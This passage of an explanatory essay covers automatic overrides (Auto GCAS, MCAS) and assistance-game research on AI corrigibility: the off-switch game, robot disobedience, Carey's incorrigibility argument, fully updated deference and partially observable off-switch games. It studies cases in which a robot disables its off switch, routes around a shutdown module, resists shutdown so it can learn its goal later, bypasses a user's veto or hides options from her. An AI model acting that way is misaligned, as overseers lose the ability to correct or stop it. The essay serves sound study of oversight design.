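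A pilot may need the override if the map is wrong, or if the pilot can see a way through that the software has not considered. An unconscious pilot, who most needs the system, cannot press the switch, so the override doesn't weaken the system in that case. But a disoriented pilot who is awake and convinced that the jet is level could block the recovery.

### Avoiding a crash comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority. Shapiro gives them as follows:

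1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the jet depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

In terms of Asimov's laws, this splits the First Law in two. The ban on causing harm comes first, the pilot's wishes come second, and the ban on allowing harm through inaction comes third. The robots at the asteroid base put both parts of the First Law above their orders.

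The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains what the ranking means in practice. If the software cannot verify the data on the aircraft's orientation, it turns itself off, because a recovery based on false data might fly the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing when it is uncertain whether a crash is imminent. Some pilots will therefore die in crashes that a system that intervened more readily would have prevented.

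Designers accept this because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them. A needless recovery can also distract or disorient pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. When designers neglect nuisance warnings, users can come to ignore warnings altogether, like doctors who dismiss nearly all drug alerts.

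### Why it waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so early in a dive Auto GCAS cannot distinguish a pilot who is attacking a target from one who is unconscious. The longer the pilot goes without pulling up, the stronger the evidence that the pilot is unconscious.

Suppose the pilot has passed out in one of 1,000 dives (all figures in this example are invented). Several seconds before the last chance to recover, all 1,000 dives look alike, and the chance that any given pilot needs help is 0.1%. At the last chance, 998 pilots have pulled up. Of the two still diving, one is unconscious and the other is waiting until the last moment to pull up, so the chance that a pilot who is still diving needs help has risen to 50%.

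If a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless recovery, the software is right to take over once the chance that the pilot would otherwise crash exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Acting early would be wrong because it would needlessly interrupt 999 pilots for each one it saved, whereas acting late would save the same pilot and interrupt only one other.

Waiting does no harm here, as long as the recovery still works when it starts. Test pilots flew at the ground in many different manoeuvres to find out how late the recovery could start. The robot at the chemical plant's valve could rarely wait this safely. If pressure is rising and gas is leaking while it waits for better evidence, the harm may already be happening.

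### How many pilots it has saved

Auto GCAS entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and an Air Force laboratory, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s and gave the same figures, though she said "at least" 13 pilots (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force's 2022 count was 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

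Lockheed Martin and the Air Force disagree about how many F-22s the software has saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three cases as a definite save. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet unaided. The F-22 also uses a simpler version of the software, which activates when the jet dives below a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The jet might still have pulled up in time without it, so an activation is weaker evidence of a save than on an F-16.

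Even so, these counts are better evidence than the Philadelphia trial's count of dropped prescriptions, because an unconscious pilot seconds from hitting the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the software. But a count of saves leaves out needless recoveries and any harm they did.

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If conditions in service were the same as in the tests, that record would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. It is weaker evidence about failures that test pilots did not think to provoke.

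The US Navy has been slower to adopt Auto GCAS, but it will begin fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. Until now, the software on these jets has only warned pilots that they might hit the ground.

### Why one override killed and the other saved

| | MCAS before the changes | Auto GCAS on the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One sensor, with no check against the other | Flight data and a terrain map, with a shutdown if it cannot verify critical data |
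| What pilots knew | Nothing before the Lion Air crash, then written instructions | That the system exists, what it does and how to override it |
| When it acted | As soon as the reading was too high | At the last chance to avoid a crash |
| How long it acted | About nine seconds at a time, with no limit on repeats | One short manoeuvre |
| What it left behind | An aircraft that pulled towards the ground | A jet flying upright and away from the ground |

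Better information would have prevented both 737 crashes, since the sensor on the other side of the nose was giving the correct reading. But bad information did not always lead to a crash, because the crew that flew from Bali to Jakarta had the same faulty sensor as flight 610 and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew knew which switches to use and used them, but still crashed.

Limiting each MCAS activation to a few seconds did not make the system safe either, because the effects added up and a pilot who corrected one activation only delayed the next. A useful limit keeps the total effect within what the pilot can undo with the time, height and strength available. Boeing's limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser does this directly.

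The consequences of a mistake also differ. If Auto GCAS takes over needlessly, the pilot usually loses a few seconds and an attack run, and ends up higher than before. When MCAS was wrong, it steered a healthy aircraft towards the ground. A designer can tolerate more uncertainty in a machine if its mistakes leave the human safe.

Auto GCAS can do that because a fighter jet has one escape manoeuvre that is nearly always safe. Transport and civilian aircraft climb less well, so the VAIL Project's software for them has to choose whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The robot at the valve may not have any safe manoeuvre.

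## A household robot that must infer what its owner wants

Auto GCAS never has to work out what a pilot wants, because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground. A household robot can't be as sure of its owner's wishes. It may know everything else relevant about a worn armchair, including the price of a new one, but not whether she is fond of the chair or would be glad to get rid of it. Her wishes are private information, which the robot can learn about only from what she says and does.

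Several mathematical models, now usually called *assistance games*, describe this situation. They assume a common payoff, so the robot wants whatever its owner wants, but it does not know what that is. Even with this shared goal, the robot in these models obeys her only if she rarely makes mistakes or it is unsure enough of its own judgement. Its obedience helps only if its understanding of what she wants is roughly right.

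### Act, shut down or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose throwing out the armchair is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. These numbers, like the others about this household, are invented.

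| The robot's choice | If she wants the chair gone (60%) | If she wants to keep it (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it out at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an owner who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because her veto removes only the bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides according to her wishes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure she wants the chair gone should wait, though it gains very little (9.9 instead of 9.8).

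The result depends on the robot treating the use of the off switch as evidence about her wishes. If she tossed a coin to decide, waiting would yield 1 on average, halfway between the values of acting and shutting down, so the robot would do better to act. The same is true of a switch that lightning might trip.

The owner makes the final decision in this game only if the robot lets her. If the robot disables the switch and acts, she loses control of it. The off switch therefore keeps working only as long as the robot calculates that waiting for her decision is its best option.

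The game also gives the robot no private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew its owner's wishes exactly might need an off switch, because she might know something about the world that the robot doesn't. A later version gives each side private information.

### An owner who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Waiting then yields

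0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This beats acting at once, which yields 2, only while e is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. The two numbers match because, when the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the robot should wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 90% sure of its guess should stop waiting once her error rate passes 10%.

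Sometimes a robot is right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler could not judge whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

They also study an owner who errs less often when more is at stake. In one version of their formula, she makes the wrong choice 45% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1 to her, but only 12% of the time when it is worth 10 or −10. If the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

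σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how steeply her approval rises with the action's value. The first term is the value of her knowledge, and the second is the value that would be lost if the same number of shutdowns happened at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure whether the action is good or bad than when it strongly expects one or the other.

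A robot made as unsure as possible about what its owner wants would have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Real people may make mistakes on important questions too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games) argues that long, complicated plans are harder to evaluate than single actions. If so, a robot would have more reason to ignore its owner's answer when it asks her to approve a plan for renovating the house than when it asks about a chair.

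A very confident robot may stop asking its owner what she wants even if she hardly ever errs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-creator of the off-switch game. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking yields 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer might mislead Rob, because he mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of that exceeds about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking. The threshold is so low because a bad booking would leave Alice worse off by at most 10, while wrongly dropping a good one could deprive her of up to 90.

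Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from listening to her. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, hearing it would never do harm. But if her answer had a 2% chance of being misleading, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. One reply is that Rob would be right to do so. Only about 16% of refusals would be mistakes, but ignoring a mistaken refusal would leave Alice 45 better off on average, while ignoring a genuine one would leave her only 5 worse off. Neth accepts this reply if Rob's initial beliefs, its *prior*, are reasonable. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they could not write down exactly what people want, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard.

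### Questions that cost something to answer

Asking also takes the owner's time. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting for her answer about the armchair yields 5, which is 3 more than acting. If the interruption reduces her payoff by more than 3, the robot should throw out the chair without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. Such a robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to keep.

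A robot with many tasks may also have good reason not to shut down when told to. If its owner orders it off to save the chair, it learns that the chair should stay, but it could still be useful in the kitchen. Over a hundred rounds of the game, its best policy is to stay on and propose something else. The post's remedy is to give her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that she sees nothing useful for it to do, so it has no reason to stay on.

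An owner may seem unreliable even when she makes no mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot has a reason to defer to her only if it tracks its uncertainty about her taste instead of relying on a single best guess.

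The same researchers' *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person choosing between options she cannot rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational to a robot that assumes she always has a preference. If four fifths of the owner's choices were like this, such a robot would estimate her error rate at 40% and would no longer have a reason to ask about the armchair. Letting her answer "I can't choose between these" would avoid the problem.

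### Orders as evidence of wishes

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a household robot gets orders every day and can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that hears an order at each step and then either follows it or does something else. The value of an action to the owner is a weighted sum of its features. For a drink, these might be its strength, sweetness and temperature. Only the owner knows the weights. She usually orders what is best for her, but she makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value.

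Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more the robot's choices are worth to the owner, on average, than her literal orders. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it must sometimes disobey to do better than her orders.

Suppose the owner always prefers one of two drinks but presses the wrong button on 20% of mornings. The robot starts with no idea which drink she prefers. She orders tea on four mornings and coffee on the fifth. Each order multiplies the odds that she prefers the drink she named by four, so after five orders the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1, in favour of tea. The robot should therefore bring tea on the fifth morning, even though she ordered coffee. In the long run, a robot that always obeys brings the right drink on 80% of mornings, while one that learns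 from her orders does so on nearly all of them, by following only the 80% of orders that were right.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, the robot can rule out any wishes that would make one of her orders a mistake, so her latest order is best according to all the wishes that remain. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns her wishes well enough to catch some of her errors. The robot gains more in the end if she errs more often, but it also takes longer to learn because her orders are weaker evidence of her wishes.

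The theorem supports robot disobedience less than it seems to, because the model assumes that the owner's wishes never change. A woman who orders coffee after four mornings of tea may just want coffee, and few people would keep a robot that brought her tea instead. The model also gives the robot no way to ask whether she meant the order. A robot that brings tea refuses her order without overriding her, since she can still make her own coffee, but it would be better for the robot to ask her first.

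### The benefit of the doubt

The best possible robot in this model may disobey its owner's first order. Suppose it knows that 90% of people in the area prefer tea, and a new owner orders coffee. Of 100 owners in the area, 90 prefer tea, and 18 of them order coffee by mistake. The other ten prefer coffee, and eight of them order it. So 18 of the 26 coffee orders, or 69%, are mistakes, and the robot should bring tea.

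A robot that uses *maximum likelihood* ignores what it believed beforehand and asks only which wishes would make the orders it has heard most probable. After one order for coffee, the answer is that she prefers coffee, so it brings coffee. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that acts on an estimate of her wishes would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. (The proof needs a technical limit on how large the estimated weights can be.)

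The maximum-likelihood robot also has the advantage of not needing to know how often the owner errs. As long as she is right more than half the time, it brings whichever drink she has ordered more often. The best possible robot uses her error rate to weigh how common tea drinkers are against her order, so a wrong estimate can change what it brings. If it thought she pressed the wrong button on only 5% of mornings, it would bring coffee.

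If the robot gives new owners the benefit of the doubt, 18 of those 26 people don't get the tea they would have preferred. This does little harm when the choice is between drinks, but the harm would be much greater if the robot had good reason to think that a first order was dangerous.

### What the robot's picture of her leaves out

Milli and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, drawing the owner's weights and each action's features at random. The maximum-likelihood robot did better than one that always obeyed. As it learned, its advantage grew towards the maximum, and it obeyed less often until it followed only the orders that were best for the owner.

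In those runs, the robot knew which features mattered. The researchers then gave it a *misspecified model*, one that leaves out or distorts something important about what the owner wants.

| The robot's model | Obedience | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Has irrelevant extra features | Higher than with the correct model | Still better than always obeying, and reaches the same maximum |
| Lacks features she cares about | Lower than it should be | Can be worse than always obeying |

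Suppose the owner has arthritis and always asks for the mug with the big handle. A robot that considers only colour and size sees no pattern in her orders, treats them as mistakes, and brings the mug it thinks she wants. A robot that considers an irrelevant extra feature, such as the mug's age, can explain more of her orders as sensible, so it obeys more of them until it learns that she doesn't care about age. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

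A robot can sometimes detect that its model of the owner's wishes is missing a feature, because she gives a sensible order that fits none of the wishes in the model. Suppose she can have no sugar, one spoon or two, and the robot assumes that she either always prefers more sugar or always prefers less. One spoon can then never be her favourite, so the robot will never follow an order for it, but such an order is a sign that the model is wrong.

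The proposed check relies on a maximum-likelihood robot with a good model following nearly any order that is the first it hears, as it should. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had heard no others. If the share it would have followed is close to one, the robot begins to act on its own estimate of its owner's wishes. If the share is clearly lower, it keeps obeying permanently. The robot that made this check did better than the one that didn't when their models were missing features, and just as well when their models had the right features.

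Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's hypotheses about what she wants don't include height above the table. Most learning methods would pick the hypothesis that best fits the push. Theirs also estimates how well even the best hypothesis explains the push, and the robot learns less when the fit is poor.

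The method has more trouble detecting that the robot's model is wrong when the robot has many hypotheses, because one of them may fit the push fairly well by chance. The robot then attributes the remaining mismatch to a slight error in her push rather than to a gap in its model. Bobu and colleagues expect that the robot would need much more input to reveal the mistake. This weakens the advice to add features, since a richer model is wrong less often but its errors are harder to detect.

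A robot that detects it is missing information can ask for it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot learn from demonstrations. The robot assumes that people probably care about a feature they always handle the same way, but may not have thought to demonstrate one that varies widely. It says which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that cover them. This helped it recover people's wishes better than random requests did, but the robot can only name features it already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to add new ones. A correction such as "Keep it near the table" names the missing feature in one sentence, though demonstrations are better at showing how much that feature matters.

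Large models are also becoming practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft without being shown the plan, which left it about 10^400 possible goals to choose among. Those goals are all arrangements of blocks, though, and there is no comparable complete list of what the members of a household might want.

### When the robot's values contain a bug

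Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these models guarantee obedience only if the programmers have made no serious mistakes, but people want an off switch mainly in case the programmers have made one. In his example, a robot's software has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that would make the robot count a large loss to the owner as a large gain.

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to its owner or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what she wants. The faulty robot mistakes the −50 for +54, so it prefers the risky action whatever she wants, and nothing she says or does can change that. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, while the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the robot.

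Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond to it. The faulty robot is sure that the action is good under every wish she might have, so her order to stop gives it no reason to stop. Carey compares several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the owner can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
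- If the faulty robot can find a way around the switch, it takes it, and she is back to an average loss.
- If the programmers reward the robot generously for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly.
- If they pay it exactly what it would have earned by carrying on, the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

Carey also shows how a robot can pass Milli and colleagues' check with a broken model. For example, a robot might not distinguish a cold wash from a hot one and record both as "wash". Its owner always washes her wool cold. The robot correctly predicts "wash" every time, so it passes the trial period. It then starts doing the laundry itself and washes everything hot. A robot that instead confused shutting down with carrying on could ignore the off switch permanently.

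A defender can reply that any off switch depends on some part of the machine working correctly. Carey agrees, but wants that part to be as small as possible. He proposes a simple shutdown module that programmers can verify rigorously and that works even if the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions is wrong. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models to future work. Papers on assistance games still tend to assume that the robot's initial model is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, follows earlier work in assuming that the human and the robot both know the prior over the human's possible goals.

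### A robot that has nothing left to learn

Another objection is that even a robot without bugs may stop deferring to its owner. The robot in the off-switch game waits for her decision because she knows something it does not, and a capable robot may be able to learn that without letting her decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* calls this an obstacle to any plan that relies on the robot's uncertainty to keep it obedient.

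In the armchair example, suppose the robot can block its off switch, watch the owner for a week, learn for certain whether she likes the chair, and then act. Watching yields 6 however often she errs when asked, while waiting for her answer yields 6 − 10e, so watching is better if she ever errs. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledged this limitation and wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

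If the robot's model of what she might want is right, she benefits too. But if the model leaves out her real wishes, a week of watching her will make the robot confident but wrong about what she wants, and she can no longer stop it.

In Arbital's example, an AI considers three goals equally likely to be right. It starts on the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third. It could pick one of them, aim for a compromise, or let itself be shut down so that the programmers, who know the right goal, can pursue it. Shutting down can easily be the best of these options, even if the programmers are less capable than the AI. But if the AI expects that it could later find out which goal is right and pursue it more effectively than they could, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

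Making the AI's uncertainty about the goal impossible to resolve does not ensure that it defers to people. The AI has a reason to defer only if it believes that people act on the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the AI has no reason to leave the decision to them and will pursue the average of the goals it considers possible.

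*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately absurd example in which an AI is sure that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know the colour. When they try to switch it off, it asks them for the colour and then makes the paperclips. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, when it should be uncertain about whether people want the paperclips at all.

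The article also prints an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which developed the objection. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that watching and learning is an action people might object to, for instance if the AI blocks a railway line while it watches, so it should ask first unless it is sure that watching is harmless. He also argues that if the AI's final understanding of human wishes were only 0.1% off, people would probably still do far better than through their own efforts.

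Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop deferring without being certain of what people value. It stops once it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting, and it can anticipate reaching that point. He thinks any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would by then have settled on something far from what they value. Even a perfect rule would not produce an AI that let people switch it off, though nobody would need to.

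According to the article, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that no evidence can correct. Carey's sign error is one example, and the robot that never considered the handle of a mug is a mild one. Russell's 0.1% figure is reassuring only if designers can tell that the error is that small. The check for missing features doesn't measure the size of the error, since the robot that confused two washing programmes would pass it.

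The harm a household robot can do by misjudging its owner also depends on whether it can resist being shut down. The argument about fully updated deference concerns an AI capable enough to keep itself running against people's wishes. If the owner can cut the robot's power, she may lose an armchair to its mistake, but she can still correct the robot afterwards.

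## A file-deletion assistant: each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the robot has no information that its owner lacks, so letting her decide loses nothing unless she makes mistakes. A software assistant, however, has usually read code that its user has not, and she knows things about her computer that it cannot check. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to cases where the human and the robot both have private information. They still share the same payoff, and the human always makes the best choice she can with what she knows. Even so, the robot's best choice is sometimes to act without asking her.

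### Running code without asking

A user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant is equally likely to write legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it wrote.

The assistant can run the code at once, drop it, or ask the user whether to run it. The user can answer yes or no, and neither side can tell the other anything else. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

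| Version and code | If the code runs | Assistant always asks | Assistant asks only about modern code | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | It works: +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 1.0, modern | The computer crashes: −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | It fails harmlessly: −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2.0, modern | It works, and faster: +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Average | | 1 | 7/4 | 2 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the average payoff from saying yes is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user says no and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, the average payoff from saying yes is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The average payoff across the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

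Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's best answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most the two can achieve without talking. Only the first row changes, because a user on version 1.0 would have turned down code that works, since she could not tell it from code that crashes her computer. The assistant also runs legacy code on version 2.0, where it fails, but a user on that version would have approved it anyway.

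The user is a better judge than the assistant here. Deciding alone, she would gain 1 on average. The assistant alone would run legacy code for an average gain of 1 and be indifferent about modern code, so its overall average would be only 1/2. The assistant should still bypass her half the time, because they do better by splitting the decision than either does alone.

The assistant never overrules a refusal from the user, because it doesn't ask her about legacy code. On version 1.0, though, she would have said no, so the assistant has avoided her veto. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result as private information leading even aligned agents to "resist shutdown". In the general game, acting at once means disabling the off switch. The payoffs are the same if the assistant merely runs a script without asking, though "resist shutdown" sounds too strong for that.

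### Who should tell whom

With full communication the average is 2, because the user on version 2.0 can now turn down legacy code. Very little communication is needed to reach that average. The assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" when it asks, and the user would then make every decision. Or she could tell the assistant her version and let it make every decision. Both arrangements yield 2, so a designer who wants to keep the user in control can have the assistant describe its code without lowering the average in this game.

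This is an instance of a general theorem. Garber and colleagues call one side's information redundant if it adds nothing useful to what the other side knows. At least one best policy has the machine always ask if its own information is redundant, and never ask if the human's is. The side that decides doesn't have to know everything, only whatever useful information the other side has. A user who can read the code herself may be unable to tell whether her disk is about to fail, but if the assistant can't tell either, it can leave the decision to her.

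Under the second half of the theorem, a machine can stop asking but doesn't have to. An assistant that knew the user's version could drop the code that would fail, ask about the code that would work, and always get a yes. The payoff would again be 2, and she would keep her veto. In a game where asking doesn't lower the payoff and users don't make mistakes, keeping an unneeded veto doesn't lower it either. Outside such a game, the veto might be worth keeping in case the assistant is wrong.

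### Better information and the joint payoff

Most real cases lie between these extremes. In all of them, improving either side's information never lowers the best average payoff the two can reach together. Garber and colleagues derive this theorem from work by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*. A pair with better information can always act as if it had the worse information, so it can do at least as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result about deference with the single-person version of this rule, in which free information never has negative value.

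In the theorem, one set of information is worse than another if it is the same information with noise added to what each side sees. The noise may depend on a coin toss that both sides share, but it must not carry one side's observations to the other. Suppose there are two hidden digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one digit and the machine sees the other, they can average at most 3/4. If the human sees only whether the digits differ and the machine sees nothing, they can average 1. The second arrangement reveals less in total, but the human makes the decision, and she only needs to know whether the digits differ.

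### A better-informed user gets fewer questions

A machine does not always defer more to a human who knows more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file-deletion game, in which the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
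| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

First suppose the user can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she says no; if it starts with 2, she says yes. When the assistant always asks, the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A code without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1, so the assistant should keep asking about both types.

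If she can see the full version number, she now approves running the code on version 1.1, where it is worth +1/2 on average. If the assistant still always asks, the average payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. Running type A code without asking was unwise before because it risked a −2, but she now approves the code in that case, so the −2 happens either way. Running type A code without asking therefore only adds the +1 on version 1.0, which she would have vetoed. This raises the average to 8/6, and the assistant asks half as often as before.

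Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. In another example from the paper, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program but sometimes introduces new ones. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and only the assistant can see how many.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
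|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can count the bugs exactly should fix them without asking when there are many, since that helps everybody, and otherwise ask. When asked, novices say yes and experts say no, for an average of 11/6. If the assistant cannot tell "some" from "many", it does best by fixing the bugs without asking whenever there are more than a few. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average is 10/6. Always asking would yield only 9/6, because an expert who can't tell how many bugs there are says no every time.

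How often a machine asks questions therefore doesn't show whether it is serving its user well. The better-informed user in the first example gets fewer questions and better results, but the assistant with the poorer view of the bugs also asks less and does worse. A designer who limited what a machine could observe to make it more deferential could get less deference and a lower payoff.

### What a question tells the user

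If an assistant asks only about modern code, a user who knows this policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern, even though the question doesn't mention the code. Garber and colleagues treat asking as an implicit message of this kind. A change in what either side knows can change which message is most useful, and the assistant may then ask in fewer situations.

In the file-deletion game, the user gives the same answers whether or not she infers anything from the assistant's question. In other games she needs to make that inference. Suppose type A code is worth +1, +2 or −4 on three versions of an operating system, and type B code is worth +1, −3 or −4. A user who sees her exact version but ignores what a question implies says yes only on the first version, since the second averages −1/2, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she could see only whether she had the third version,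 she would say yes on both of the others. The assistant could then drop type B code and ask about type A, for an average payoff of 1/2.

The extra detail made this user worse off because it led her to veto good code. If she had understood that a question meant type A, she could have approved the code on the second version too. The theorem about better information doesn't hold for users who don't make such inferences, and a well-meaning machine may even have a reason to keep them less informed.

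Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study that possibility in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In one example, a user chooses from a list of versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of her system. It cannot talk to her, but it can remove items from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whatever she picks will work. Each deletion on its own removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. If the assistant can tell her this, it no longer needs to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues add that real communication takes time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other, so the incentive to hide things could remain in practice.

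### A few words can mean fewer questions

If the machine can report everything it sees, it can always ask the human. But Garber and colleagues show that when its vocabulary is limited, adding a message can make it ask less often. The table below adapts their example. The human sees one of four situations and the machine sees one of three kinds of code, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

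| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Situation 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Situation 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Situation 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

With no messages, the machine does best by asking every time. The human says yes only in situation 4, and the average is 60/12 = 5. With two possible messages, the machine should ask only about codes 1 and 2, which are disastrous in the wrong situation, and use the messages to tell the human which of the two it has. It should run code 3 without asking. The average rises to 79/12, or about 6.6. With three messages, the machine can name the code every time, so it can ask every time again, and the average is 83/12, or about 6.9.

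With two messages, always asking would be only slightly worse, at 78/12. A designer might gladly accept that small loss to preserve the human's veto, and adding the third message would remove the loss. The paper's own payoffs make the two policies exactly equal, so the table rescales the payoffs and raises one slightly to break the tie.

A message from the human can make the machine defer more often. In another example, the machine asks the human in 20% of cases when she can tell it nothing, and in 40% when she can first send one of two messages. From her message, the machine learns enough to propose actions that would otherwise have been too risky, and it leaves some of those for her to approve.

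### A valve that is dangerous to open and dangerous to leave shut

In the file-deletion game, doing nothing is always worth 0. In the general game, doing nothing can also cause harm, and the decision depends on how much better or worse acting is than doing nothing. The following variation returns to the chemical plant. It is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented.

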